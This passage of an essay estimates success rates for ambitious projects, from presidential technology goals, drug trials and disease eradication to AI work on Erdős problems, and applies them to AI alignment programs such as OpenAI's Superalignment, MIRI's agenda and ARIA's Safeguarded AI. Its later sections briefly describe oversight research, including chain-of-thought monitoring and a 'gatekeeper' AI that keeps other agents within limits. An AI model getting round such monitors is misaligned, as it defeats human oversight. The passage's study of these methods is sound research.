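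| 1989, George H. W. Bush | Astronauts on Mars by 2019 | Never carried out | No |
| 1993, Clinton | An 80-mpg family car, with production prototypes by 2004 | Concept cars only; replaced in 2002 | No |
| 2004, George W. Bush | Astronauts back on the Moon by 2020 | Obama canceled it in 2010 | No |

Four of the 14 goals succeeded, a rate of 29%. Of the five that involved flying astronauts, only Apollo met its target date. The Space Review likewise concludes from the record of later presidents that Kennedy was an outlier.

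Some of these cases were easy to code. President Johnson announced the orbiting laboratory at a press conference, with a budget of $1.5 billion for the whole program (Johnson, 1965, *President Johnson's Statement on MOL*). By the time the program was cancelled, the Air Force had spent $1.56 billion without launching a crew. That total comes from *History of MOL*, published by the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites.

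Others required judgment. Kennedy asked only to "accelerate" Rover, which is too vague to test. But the June 1961 article *Rover*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives 1966 or 1967 as the planned date of the first flight, so flight seems a fair test. Kennedy said the supersonic airliner should be "commercially successful", as HistoryNet recounts, and later told Congress that the government would pay no more than $750 million toward it. The United States never finished one, so there is no need to judge whether it would have made money.

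Nixon's clean car is the hardest to classify as a success or failure. Nixon (1970), in *Special Message to the Congress on Environmental Quality*, promised an "unconventionally powered, virtually pollution free automobile" but did not define "virtually" or say whether one prototype would be enough. GAO's *Research and Development* (2002) describes a new federal program to develop cars with no polluting emissions, which suggests that the government did not think it had met the goal 27 years after the deadline.

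### How the rate moves

Small changes to the rules move the rate a long way.

| Rule or meaning of success | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every goal counts, and it has to be met as planned | 4 of 14 | 29% |
| Late success also counts, which adds the shuttle | 5 of 14 | 36% |
| Working test hardware also counts, which adds Rover and the 70-mpg cars | 7 of 14 | 50% |
| Only the main goal of each announcement counts, and it has to be met as planned | 2 of 11 | 18% |
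| The first rule, with the Manhattan Project added | 5 of 15 | 33% |

The 50% figure is not absurd, because an engineer might reasonably count a successful engine test as a success. NASA's *Rocket Systems Area* reports that the Atomic Energy Commission successfully tested a second-generation nuclear rocket engine dozens of times in 1969. But an engine on a test stand resembles a promising alignment method that nobody has used on a dangerous system, so a forecaster who wants the odds of a full solution should use a stricter definition of success.

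The fall to 18% comes entirely from the choice of unit. Three of the four successes come from Kennedy's speech. Two of those, the satellite systems, were much easier than a Moon landing, and it is debatable whether they belong in a class of moonshots. An entry rule based on deadlines and budgets doesn't account for difficulty, and a stricter rule would need expert ratings of difficulty recorded at the time.

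Of the three moonshots people cite most often, only Apollo is on the list. The Manhattan Project is missing because it was secret. President Roosevelt gave tentative approval in January 1942, and the War Department discouraged members of Congress from asking questions. When congressional leaders agreed to fund it in February 1944, they "remained completely in the dark", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The Human Genome Project also fails the rule, since two federal agencies organized it and no president announced it as a goal.

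The sample excludes the Manhattan Project because adding it would mean choosing a known success for its fame. A rule that admits secret programs has to admit all of them, and there is no complete list. Some succeeded, such as the satellite program from which the United States recovered spy photographs in 1960. Others may have failed without anyone outside the government hearing of them.

The list of public goals is also incomplete. It leans toward space because historians have written so much about presidents and space. A wider search would add Nixon's request in 1971 for $100 million to find a cure for cancer, Reagan's order in 1984 to build a permanently crewed space station within a decade, and Clinton's call in 1997 for an AIDS vaccine within ten years. All three efforts missed their goals. The search would also add the Covid-19 vaccine, which the Trump administration hoped to have by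 the end of 2020 and which arrived that December. With these four, the count is 5 in 18, or 28%, almost the same as before. The agreement is only weakly reassuring, because people remember these cases too. A more recent goal, Trump's plan in 2025 for a "Golden Dome" missile shield by January 2029, would enter as a censored case.

Most of the failures ended because they lost funding. Congress balked at a Mars plan that would have cost at least $500 billion. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation closed after oil prices fell, and the orbiting laboratory lost out to the Vietnam War, Apollo and better uncrewed satellites. Even strong political support did not always save a project. Smithsonian Magazine notes that Congress endorsed the 2004 Moon plan in two laws, in 2005 and 2008, before it was cancelled.

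These cancellations partly reflect politics rather than technical difficulty, so a forecaster has some reason to expect better odds for a project with a patient, well-funded sponsor. But money problems and technical problems are hard to separate. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the supersonic airliner fell behind schedule because contractors failed to meet technical standards, and such delays make a program easier to cut. Excluding every canceled program would also leave a sample made up almost entirely of successes.

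### The biases that remain

Even a complete list of announced goals would leave out those that advisers talked presidents out of. Kennedy consulted Vice President Johnson and the head of NASA before the 1961 speech, and wanted a program that the United States had a strong chance of completing before the Soviet Union. The Federation of American Scientists points out that a person had already orbited the Earth by then, so a Moon landing looked difficult but far from impossible. Such screening raises the success rate of announced goals, so a forecaster should lower that rate when applying it to an alignment agenda that no skeptical outsider has examined.

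However, the screening is not very reliable. In March 1964 President Johnson called the technical challenge of the supersonic airliner "manageable" and expected the main problem to be financial. Presidents also have reasons to announce goals that nobody has screened carefully, since a bold promise carries little political risk when its deadline is decades away. The plan to reach Mars by 2019 was announced thirty years before its deadline, which gave later presidents time to drop it. Poorly screened goals lower the success rate, and nobody knows whether this effect is larger than the effect of screening.

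Thin records are a separate problem. In 1966 the Air Force assigned a historian to the orbiting laboratory for two days a week and planned several volumes that would run through to flight operations. The historian was still working on the plans and policies of 1967 when the program ended. The foreword to the history, released by the NRO, explains that three more chapters covered the cancellation and that everything went into a single volume. *Manned Orbiting Laboratory Declassified* reports that in late 2015, 46 years after the program ended, the agency released hundreds of photographs and documents about its real purpose, which was to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit. Before then, an outsider could code the laboratory as a failure but could not properly judge its aims.

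Leaving out cases whose records are too thin to code brings back the bias that the sampling frame was supposed to remove. It is better to keep them, mark their outcomes as unknown and calculate the rate twice, first counting them all as failures and then as successes. If a sample has 4 successes, 10 failures and 6 unknown cases, the true rate lies between 20% and 50%. The lower figure is usually closer to the truth, because programs that succeed tend to leave better records.

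## Success rates in samples that count every attempt

Drug companies leave better records of their failures than most research programs do, because they need a regulator's permission before they test a new compound in people. Commercial databases then follow each drug until it reaches the market or its maker abandons it. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021), a report by the American biotechnology trade group BIO and two partners, uses one such database to cover 9,704 development programs from 2011 to 2020. A program was one drug for one disease, and success meant approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. A program entering human trials had a 7.9% chance of success.

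| Stage | Share that move on | Chance of approval from the start of this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I: first tests in people, mainly for safety | 52.0% | 7.9% |
| Phase II: first tests of whether the drug works | 28.9% | 15.1% |
| Phase III: large trials | 57.8% | 52.4% |
| Regulator's review | 90.6% | 90.6% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the shares from that stage onward. Drugs fail most often in Phase II, when researchers first find out whether the idea works in patients. A drug that gets through Phase II has a better than even chance of approval, more than six times its chance at the outset. Anyone who applies a success rate from medicine to an alignment program therefore has to say which stage the program has reached. If nobody has yet made the program's central method work on a real model, it is at best like a drug in Phase I or II.

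Chi Heem Wong, Kien Wei Siah and Andrew Lo (2019), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, estimated a 13.8% success rate for the same stages, using data on more than 21,000 compounds from 2000 to 2015. They traced each drug's path and filled in phases that the database had missed. The estimates from these two careful studies differ by a factor of almost two, even though they cover the same industry and overlapping years. Success rates vary much more by type of disease. In the 2019 study, cancer drugs succeeded 3.4% of the time and vaccines against infectious diseases 33.4%.

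Most compounds fail in the laboratory or in animals, and neither study includes those failures. BIO's method also counts a program in a phase only once it moves on or its sponsor stops it, which leaves out drugs that a company has shelved without saying so. Both gaps make the odds look better than they are for someone starting from an idea.

### Eradication campaigns and federal technology programs

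Disease eradication campaigns are a far smaller sample, but a nearly complete one, because no one can try to eradicate a disease worldwide in secret. A campaign counts here if it was international, began in 1900 or later, and explicitly aimed to eradicate a human disease. The usual list has seven such campaigns.

| Disease | Campaign began | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hookworm | 1909 | Cases fell in many places, but the disease survived |
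| Yellow fever | 1915 | Abandoned after researchers found that wild monkeys also carry the virus |
| Yaws | 1952 | Cases fell by about 95%, then governments lost interest and the disease came back |
| Malaria | 1955 | The World Health Organization gave up the goal in 1969 |
| Smallpox | 1959 | Last natural case in 1977 |
| Guinea worm | 1980s | Still running; cases fell from about 3.5 million a year to 15 in 2024 |
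| Polio | 1988 | Still running; two of the three wild strains are gone |

One success in seven is 14%. The Guinea worm and polio campaigns are unfinished, so they are censored cases, and if both eventually succeed the rate will rise to 43%. But both missed their original deadlines, as did the smallpox campaign. Health officials gave themselves ten years when they intensified the smallpox campaign in 1967, and the last natural case occurred about ten months after that deadline. By the rule used for the presidents' technology goals, which required a program to meet its planned date, none of the seven has succeeded.

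The campaign to eradicate yellow fever failed for a reason its planners could not have known at the start. Mosquito control worked well in cities, but the virus also circulated among jungle animals, which no city campaign could reach, whereas smallpox has no animal host. A forecaster comparing the two diseases in 1915 would have had little reason to rate yellow fever as harder to eradicate. An alignment agenda could have a similar obstacle that nobody has found yet.

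In *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991), Linda Cohen and Roger Noll studied six large federal programs that tried to develop technology for commercial use: the supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the Clinch River breeder reactor, synthetic fuel from coal, and solar cells. They asked whether each had achieved its objectives and been worth the effort. Only the satellite program passed, a success rate of 17%. The solar program made real progress before the government cut it back, so a more generous coder could count it as a success too, which would raise the rate to 33%.

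Cohen and Noll chose these programs as case studies for learning about politics, so the sample isn't a full list of such efforts. It also overlaps with the tally of presidential goals, which includes the airliner, the shuttle, synthetic fuels and communications satellites. Both samples have low success rates, partly because they count some of the same failures.

### How far the definition of success can move a rate

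Every project in Flyvbjerg's transport data was built, so by the simplest definition all of them succeeded. *Survival of the Un-fittest* (Flyvbjerg, 2013) reports that, of 258 projects in 20 countries, nine out of ten went over budget. If success means staying within budget, the rate is about 10%, and it did not improve over the 70 years the data cover. In a second sample of 208 projects, planners overestimated traffic for nine out of ten rail projects, and rail lines carried on average about half the passengers forecast.

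Flyvbjerg's team included projects in the sample if they could get the data. Owners of badly run projects have the least reason to release their data, so the true proportion of projects within budget may be even lower.

The Channel Tunnel can be counted as either a success or a failure. Its owner told investors that a 10% allowance for unforeseen construction costs would be reasonable. Construction went 80% over budget and financing 140% over, while revenue was half the forecast. Flyvbjerg cites an evaluation which concluded that the British economy would have been better off without the tunnel. But trains do run under the sea between England and France, so the project was a success if the question is whether such a tunnel could be built.

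Flyvbjerg has since built a much larger database, which also covers other kinds of projects, including software, power plants and the Olympic Games. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report that 47.9% of its more than 16,000 projects finished on or under budget. Only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the benefits they had promised. The success rate for the same projects therefore falls almost a hundredfold when schedule and benefits count as well as budget. An alignment moonshot also has to meet several conditions, including finding a method that works and having it ready in time for the systems it is meant for.

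### The half-life of a conjecture

Mathematics comes closer to the theoretical side of alignment research, and a proof is much easier to recognize than a worthwhile tunnel. Bergal's sample of Wikipedia conjectures, compiled in 2014 and updated in 2020, counts either a proof or a disproof as success. With the fitted half-life of 117 years, a quarter of the conjectures should still be open after 234 years. The chance of a resolution within t years is

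1 − 2^(−t/117)

This comes to 2% in four years, 6% in ten and 26% in fifty. Bergal rounds the half-life to about 100 years and suggests it could help set a prior for open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that they resemble mathematical ones.

Bergal also warns that the figure applies to conjectures people remember as notable, which may bias it in either direction. If people forget old unsolved conjectures, the true half-life is longer. But conjectures can also become famous because nobody who tried could solve them, in which case the half-life for ordinary conjectures is shorter. The far end of the curve is based on few cases. The fit excludes the last point, at 750 years, because no conjecture in the sample had stayed open that long and the fitting function could not handle a zero.

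Nobody knows the net effect of these errors. The second may matter more for alignment, because it is a new research problem that several generations of experts have not yet had the chance to try and fail to solve. Someone who assumes it is as hard as a famous conjecture could be too pessimistic.

### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems and offered cash prizes for many of them. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website, along with some problems by other people that Erdős had popularized. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the site held 1,217 problems by September 1, 2026, and 652 of them were unsolved. The other 565 had been solved, a success rate of 46%.

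That is high compared with Bergal's curve, which would take about 105 years to reach 46%. Erdős posed problems for roughly six decades, and few of them are that old. The rate is probably high because the list contains many easier problems. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, say the entries vary hugely in difficulty, importance and how much effort anyone had put into them. The list is also incomplete, since Erdős posed thousands of problems and Bloom has collected just over 1,200.

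AI began to change the rate in late 2025. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that 111 problems on the site went from open to solved from January 2024 to August 2025, or between five and six a month. AI tools helped to solve about 100 more between October 2025 and February 2026, or roughly 25 a month, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*

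Most of that early help was literature search. Language models found old papers that had already solved a problem, sometimes without mentioning Erdős. On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-generated proof for problem 333, believing it was the first of its kind. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem in 1977. A count of problems marked solved therefore mixes new proofs with rediscovered ones, and the denominator of "open" problems includes some that had already been solved.

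Two Google DeepMind studies report how many problems their AI systems attempted as well as how many they solved. In January 2026, one team reported that its system had found new solutions to four of 700 conjectures the site listed as open (0.6%), and forgotten solutions to nine more. In May, another team ran its best agent on the 353 problem statements that volunteers had translated into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The agent resolved nine (2.5%) and cost a few hundred dollars per problem.

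Even here the number of successes depends on who counts them. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the nine statements belonged to seven problems, because some were parts or variants of others. The agent had unambiguously resolved four of the seven. Two remain open, and the status of the seventh depends on what "density" means in one part of it. The agent disproved the claim on one reading and proved it on another, while a third reading is still open.

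### Tao's warning and the missing denominators

Few announcements of AI results include the number of attempts, which creates survivorship bias. The mathematician Terence Tao described the record in early 2026 as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures", in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. In a lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, he said, "Successes are announced and failures are not."

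On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had advanced ten problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade, at a cost of under $2,000 each. The same day, the programmer Simon Willison remarked on his blog that there was no news on how many other problems OpenAI had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution (Willison, 2026). The success rate would be 100% if OpenAI tried only those ten problems and 1% if it tried a thousand.

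Adamczewski, of the research institute Epoch AI, and Bloom designed a benchmark to avoid this problem. In August 2026 Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the open part of the Erdős list, looking for the hardest and most interesting. Each had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. A model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours, and succeeds only if a computer verifies its proof or disproof. This is close to an ideal sampling frame because the list, the budget and the test for success were settled before anyone knew the results.

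Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) contains 68 problems. Of the first five models tested, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none. These scores may understate what the models can do, because a model sometimes finds a correct argument but fails to write it in Lean. By October 29, though, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the problems (25%), counting solutions from anyone by any method.

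The 3% is the chance that one model solves a given conjecture on one small budget, so it resembles a success rate for programs. The 25% is a success rate for goals, because it is the chance that somebody solves the conjecture within three months, however many attempts that takes.

Bergal's curve would predict about 0.1 solutions among 68 conjectures in three months, and the actual count of 17 is well over a hundred times that. Most of the gap must come from AI, but the 17 solutions are not all independent evidence, because many came from OpenAI's October release. The 68 entries also include three mutually exclusive statements about a single problem and seven entries about the same type of number set, so one new idea could settle several.

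### Four thousand attempts

The October release is the largest published sample of attempts on open problems, and this time OpenAI reported how many problems its model had attempted. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was releasing statistics on the attempted problems along with the proofs. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports about 4,000 attempted problems and 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI grouped into 372 sets of related results.

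Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of 9%. But Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that only 63% of the 372 were full solutions, while another 27% settled special cases. Counting only the full solutions, about 234, lowers the rate to 6%. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days, too few to change the figure. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%, which shows that a success rate means little without the list of problems attempted.

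The release still leaves a lot out. Someone at OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, and a list weighted toward the fields where language models do best would raise the success rate. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but that average excludes the computing used on the 3,600 or so problems that yielded no result.

The results covered 90 of the 500 problems that AI models rank as the most important in mathematics. That is 18%, about twice the overall rate, though one might expect the famous problems to have fared worst. If OpenAI didn't attempt all 500, the rate per attempt was even higher. Perhaps the rate was higher because OpenAI spent more computing on these problems. Importance is also a poor guide to how hard a problem is for a machine, as became clear over the next two months.

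Bernhard Riemann posed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It specifies where a certain function can equal zero, and therefore how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The October release included a long proof that ruled out zeros in a quarter of the region where they might have been. Someone coding outcomes that month would have recorded a partial result. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that on November 20 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the full hypothesis with the help of internal Claude models.

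Bergal's curve is consistent with how long this took, since it implies that 37% of conjectures should still be open after 167 years. But it also implies that any open conjecture has only a 0.6% chance of being solved in a given year, and a forecaster who used it in January 2026 would have been badly wrong about mathematics as a whole. The curve assumes a constant rate of solution, and AI changed that rate within about a year.

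No complete count of solved Erdős problems exists for the end of 2026. Adding the solutions from Bloom's selection to the August figure gives at least about 580 solved problems out of 1,217, or 48%. The true number is probably higher, because OpenAI's model was not restricted to that selection. Human effort has also shifted. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that there was no point in trying any more. Future solutions will therefore reflect what AI systems can do far more than how hard the problems are for people.

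An AI system can quickly try thousands of conjectures because a computer can check each proof. The parts of alignment research that someone has stated as precise conjectures could speed up in the same way. Most of the alignment problem is not in that form, and putting it there is part of the work. Even a short question about sets of whole numbers led to a dispute over what "density" meant, and "in line with human intentions" is much more open to competing readings.

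### Why the rates differ

| Sample | Cases | Success means | Time allowed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs entering human trials (BIO) | 9,704 programs | US approval | About 10 years on average | 8% |
| Drugs entering human trials (Wong, Siah and Lo) | Over 21,000 compounds | Approval | Up to 16 years | 14% |
| Campaigns to eradicate a human disease | 7 | No natural cases anywhere | Decades | 14% |
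| Federal commercial technology programs | 6 | Met its aims and was worth the effort | Until about 1990 | 17% |
| Transport projects | 258 | Finished within budget | Until completion | About 10% |
| Conjectures on Wikipedia | Not fixed in advance | Proof or disproof | 10 years | 6% |
| Whole Erdős list, August 2026 | 1,217 | Marked as solved | Mostly 30 years or more | 46% |
| Selected Erdős conjectures, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | Computer-checked proof or disproof | 72 hours and $300 | 3% |
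| Selected Erdős conjectures, anyone | 68 | Solved by any method | Under 3 months | 25% |
| OpenAI's October 2026 attempts | About 4,000 | Full solution | One model's attempts | 6% |

Differences in ambition explain some of the spread in success rates. Vaccines against infectious diseases succeed ten times as often as cancer drugs, although similar companies develop both under the same rules. A sample can also be easy because someone has already checked that its problems have solutions, an assurance nobody can offer about alignment. In the second round of First Proof, a contest for AI systems, mathematicians set ten research problems that they had solved but not yet published. Adamczewski and Bloom report that at least one system earned a passing grade on seven of the ten.

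The definition of success can matter even more, as Flyvbjerg's larger database shows. AlphaEvolve is another example. Tao and three colleagues tried this Google DeepMind system on 67 mathematical problems in 2025. It improved on the best known result in 23 cases and equaled it in 36, according to Quanta Magazine. The success rate is 34% if the system has to beat the earlier result and 88% if matching it is enough. For alignment, the stricter figures in samples like this are the relevant ones, because a method that only does as well as existing ones does not solve the problem.

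Tables of success rates often omit time, so it is easy to overlook. The 46% for the Erdős list reflects decades of work by many people, and the success curve for Bergal's conjectures would take 117 years to reach 50%. OpenAI gave its Superalignment team four years. In that time, the average successful drug gets less than halfway through its trials and review, and the conjecture curve, which predates the recent surge in AI mathematics, reaches only 2%.

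## What became of earlier alignment programs

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team ten months into a planned four years. Earlier alignment programs like this one resemble a new alignment moonshot more closely than bridge projects or drug development do. But their record is short and untidy, and anyone working from memory will recall a few famous names and miss the rest. Surveys of the field published at the time can serve as a sampling frame, since their compilers listed research agendas before knowing how most of them would turn out.

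### Eleven proposals from 2020

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares the leading ideas of the time. It evaluates whether each proposal trains a model toward the right goal, whether the model would adopt that goal, and whether the method could compete with less careful ones on cost and performance.

Five of the 11 proposals rely on amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with the help of copies of a model, developers train the model on the results, and the cycle repeats. Two rely on reward modeling, in which a model learns from human judgments what to aim for. In the recursive version, AI assistants help people make those judgments. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge, in the hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones.

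A rough coding of what happened to them, based on later surveys, looks like this.

| Main idea | Proposals | What happened | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | 5 | Researchers moved on to AI-written critiques and recursive reward modeling | Absorbed |
| Reward modeling | 2 | AI companies adopted training from human feedback; Superalignment planned to use the recursive version | Absorbed |
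| Reinforcement learning checked with transparency tools | 1 | Became part of general interpretability work | Absorbed |
| Debate | 1 | Went by other names in 2023; active under its own name in 2025 | Running |
| Microscope AI: study a model to learn what it knows, without deploying it | 1 | No separate entry in the 2025 survey | Unknown |
| STEM AI: train a model only on science and mathematics | 1 | No separate entry in the 2025 survey | Unknown |

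No proposal has solved alignment. Eight of the 11 became part of other work, but five of those eight are versions of amplification, with the same outcome. If the proposals are grouped by main idea, three of six groups became part of other work. The paper is also a better sample of ideas than of programs, since a survey can include proposals that no one hired staff to pursue.

### How the yearly surveys record an ending

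Since 2023 a small group of researchers has published a yearly "shallow review" of technical AI safety. *Appendices to the live agendas*, which accompanied the first review, includes a "graveyard" of 17 ideas that seemed dead. None of the entries gives a date or a clear reason for the idea being abandoned. Four have question marks, so the compilers were unsure about them.

About half of the entries on the list mention a successor or other people continuing the work. For example, impact measures, which penalize an AI system for side effects, had become "power aversion". Other entries give only a name. One is quantilizers, systems that choose at random among the better actions instead of always taking the best one, which makes them less likely to exploit a flaw in their goal. A funder who had backed quantilizers could not learn from the list whether the idea had failed or its researchers had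 changed jobs.

Some inactive programs later revived. Debate was in the 2023 graveyard, but *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gave it its own heading and listed six papers or posts. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) put Anthropic's work on externalized reasoning oversight among the agendas with no public output. This approach involves getting a model to reason in readable text and then checking the text. A year later the same basic idea, now called chain-of-thought monitoring, had 17 outputs.

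The surveys also miss programs that are still running, so absence from a later survey is weak evidence that a program has ended. One researcher who was trying to base AI motivation on human social instincts appeared in the 2023 list but not in the 2024 one. The researcher pointed this out in the comments while posting plans for the coming year, and the compilers restored the entry. The compilers acknowledge that in 2024 they spent about an hour on each agenda, used only public information, and included whatever seemed relevant to them.

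The 2023 survey listed five agendas under the heading of end-to-end solutions, which is close to the definition of a moonshot. Roughly 22 people in total worked on them.

| Agenda in 2023 | Aim | Position in 2025 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | A mathematical theory of agents and of what it means for one to be aligned with another | Still publishing | Running |
| Open Agency Architecture | AI that plans inside a detailed model of the world, with formal proofs that its plans are acceptable | Led to Britain's Safeguarded AI program | Absorbed |
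| Provably safe systems | AI that must supply a safety proof for each action it recommends | Grouped with similar work as "guaranteed-safe AI" | Absorbed |
| Cognitive emulation | AI restricted to humanlike reasoning | No separate entry | Unknown |
| Question-answer counterfactual intervals | AI that works out its own goal from a formal mathematical definition | No separate entry | Unknown |

After two years, only one of the five programs was clearly running under its original name. Programs this small can disappear when two or three people leave. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an earlier survey, lists an effort of four to six people that started in spring 2022 and a project on truthful AI with about ten people.

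### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. That December the team published an experiment on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. A model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman system. On language tasks, GPT-4 then performed at about the level of GPT-3.5, far better than its supervisor but short of its own full ability.

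In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI, and the company disbanded their Superalignment team. The 2024 shallow review lists another OpenAI team, AGI Readiness, in its graveyard, but only "the name" of the Superalignment team. A reader objected in the comments that press reports had described the whole team as dissolved, and that Leike had complained that the company was not supplying the computing power it had promised. The reader had also seen no new OpenAI work on the automated alignment researcher that the team was supposed to build. The reply was that OpenAI's Alignment Science group was carrying on a relevant part of the agenda.

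Accounts of what became of OpenAI's Superalignment program differ because they count different things. The team ended, some of its agenda passed to another group, and its best-known method, weak-to-strong generalization, spread to other organizations. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) estimates that between 2 and 20 people were working on the method full-time. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, now leads a similar group at Anthropic. But a funder who had backed the program in 2023 would have to record that it ended without reaching its goal.

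The original deadline of July 2027 has not yet passed. The team lost its leaders and its priority within the company so early that its closure is poor evidence about whether an automated alignment researcher could have worked.

### MIRI's mathematical program

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had much longer to pursue its program. In 2014 it set out a technical agenda to work out in theory how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions, so that developers would later have a sound theory to build on. One problem was how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved. In 2016 MIRI researchers published an answer called logical induction, an algorithm whose probabilities no efficient betting strategy can exploit for unlimited profit while risking only a limited amount.

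MIRI began a second line of research in 2017 and kept most of it private. In 2020 it announced that this work had largely failed, meaning its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. The 2024 shallow review calls MIRI "a policy org now" and lists its theoretical program as defunct, but says some of the researchers still work on alignment elsewhere. The 2025 review lists ten outputs in agent foundations, the field they helped create.

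The reason MIRI's program ended is harder to classify than the reason OpenAI's did. MIRI's leaders concluded that the mathematics would arrive too late, although nobody had shown it to be wrong or useless. The same worry had held back Germany's atomic bomb program. A moonshot that has to be ready before a dangerous system exists fails if it is too slow, so this case belongs closer to the failed ideas than to the programs that ran out of money.

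Logical induction is also in the 2023 graveyard, even though it is one of MIRI's clearest successes. An agenda stops being active once its work is finished, so anyone who treats the graveyard as a list of failures will count some solved subproblems against the field.

### Ambitious interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computations a neural network performs. The goal of the ambitious version is a complete account, built from the network's smallest parts, so that developers could find a dangerous plan or motive in a model and then remove it or delete the model. This work took shape around 2020, when researchers at OpenAI traced small "circuits" of connected neurons in image-recognition networks. Several companies and nonprofits have since pursued it, so it has no single budget or deadline.

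By 2024 the main technique was the sparse autoencoder. A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites that activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognizable concept. Anthropic used the technique to extract millions of features from one of its commercial models.

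The results were impressive but fell short of the complete account. The 2024 review reports that most bottom-up groups were not seeking a full reconstruction, only an account principled enough to expose problems such as deception. It also lists critics who argued that the features depend heavily on the data used to find them. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority after finding that simpler methods were better at detecting harmful requests.

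Some researchers then adopted a more modest goal. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes using lightweight tools on specific safety problems "rather than pursuing complete mechanistic reverse-engineering". The 2025 review lists three outputs on this pragmatic approach, compared with 33 on reverse engineering and 44 on sparse autoencoders and related methods. The more ambitious program is still running in late 2026, and nobody has fully explained a frontier model.

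This is the only one of the four cases in which experiments gave researchers a technical reason to lower their aims. Even here, the evidence counts against only one method, and another might still reach the original goal.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI program

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) published its plan for Safeguarded AI in early 2024 and began the program in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes a "gatekeeper" AI that would understand the risks of other AI agents and keep them within agreed limits, for instance when balancing an electricity grid. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann recalls that the program also had a larger aim, which was to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers, by showing that AI could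 be useful under mathematical safety guarantees.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI program had three parts: mathematical tools, AI systems that could use them, and applications. For the second part, ARIA offered a single £18 million grant, with applications due on October 1, 2025, but never awarded it. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. A dedicated team seemed much less valuable because ordinary commercial models would probably soon have many of the skills it was meant to develop. When Dalrymple told colleagues that the program would probably select no team, ARIA's technology chief asked whether they should stop it immediately.

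ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency then dropped a planned second round of application projects on physical systems such as power grids and moved the focus to cybersecurity. The first round was meant to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to AI than a general-purpose chatbot. That plan relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA now considers false. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the program would work on making society more resilient instead.

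Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who remains an adviser. The mathematical tools received the £18 million, about 30% of a £59 million budget. ARIA is also funding eight cybersecurity projects, and one round of further proposals closes on October 31, 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. The program is due to end in late 2027.

Safeguarded AI is still running, but anyone coding its outcome against its launch documents should record that it has dropped its most ambitious aim, the gatekeeper consensus. ARIA says its conviction in the program's vision is unchanged. If the new tools succeed, someone compiling a later list could easily count the whole program as a success.

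### Why the programs ended or changed

| Program | Began | Code in late 2026 | Main reason for the ending or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | 2023 | Ended in 2024 | It lost its leaders and its priority within the company |
| MIRI's mathematical program | 2014 | Ended in 2024 | Leaders no longer expected it to succeed in time |
| Ambitious interpretability | About 2020 | Running, though many researchers have narrower aims | A leading method did worse than hoped on practical tasks |
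| Safeguarded AI | 2024 | Running, with a changed goal | AI advanced faster than its planners expected |

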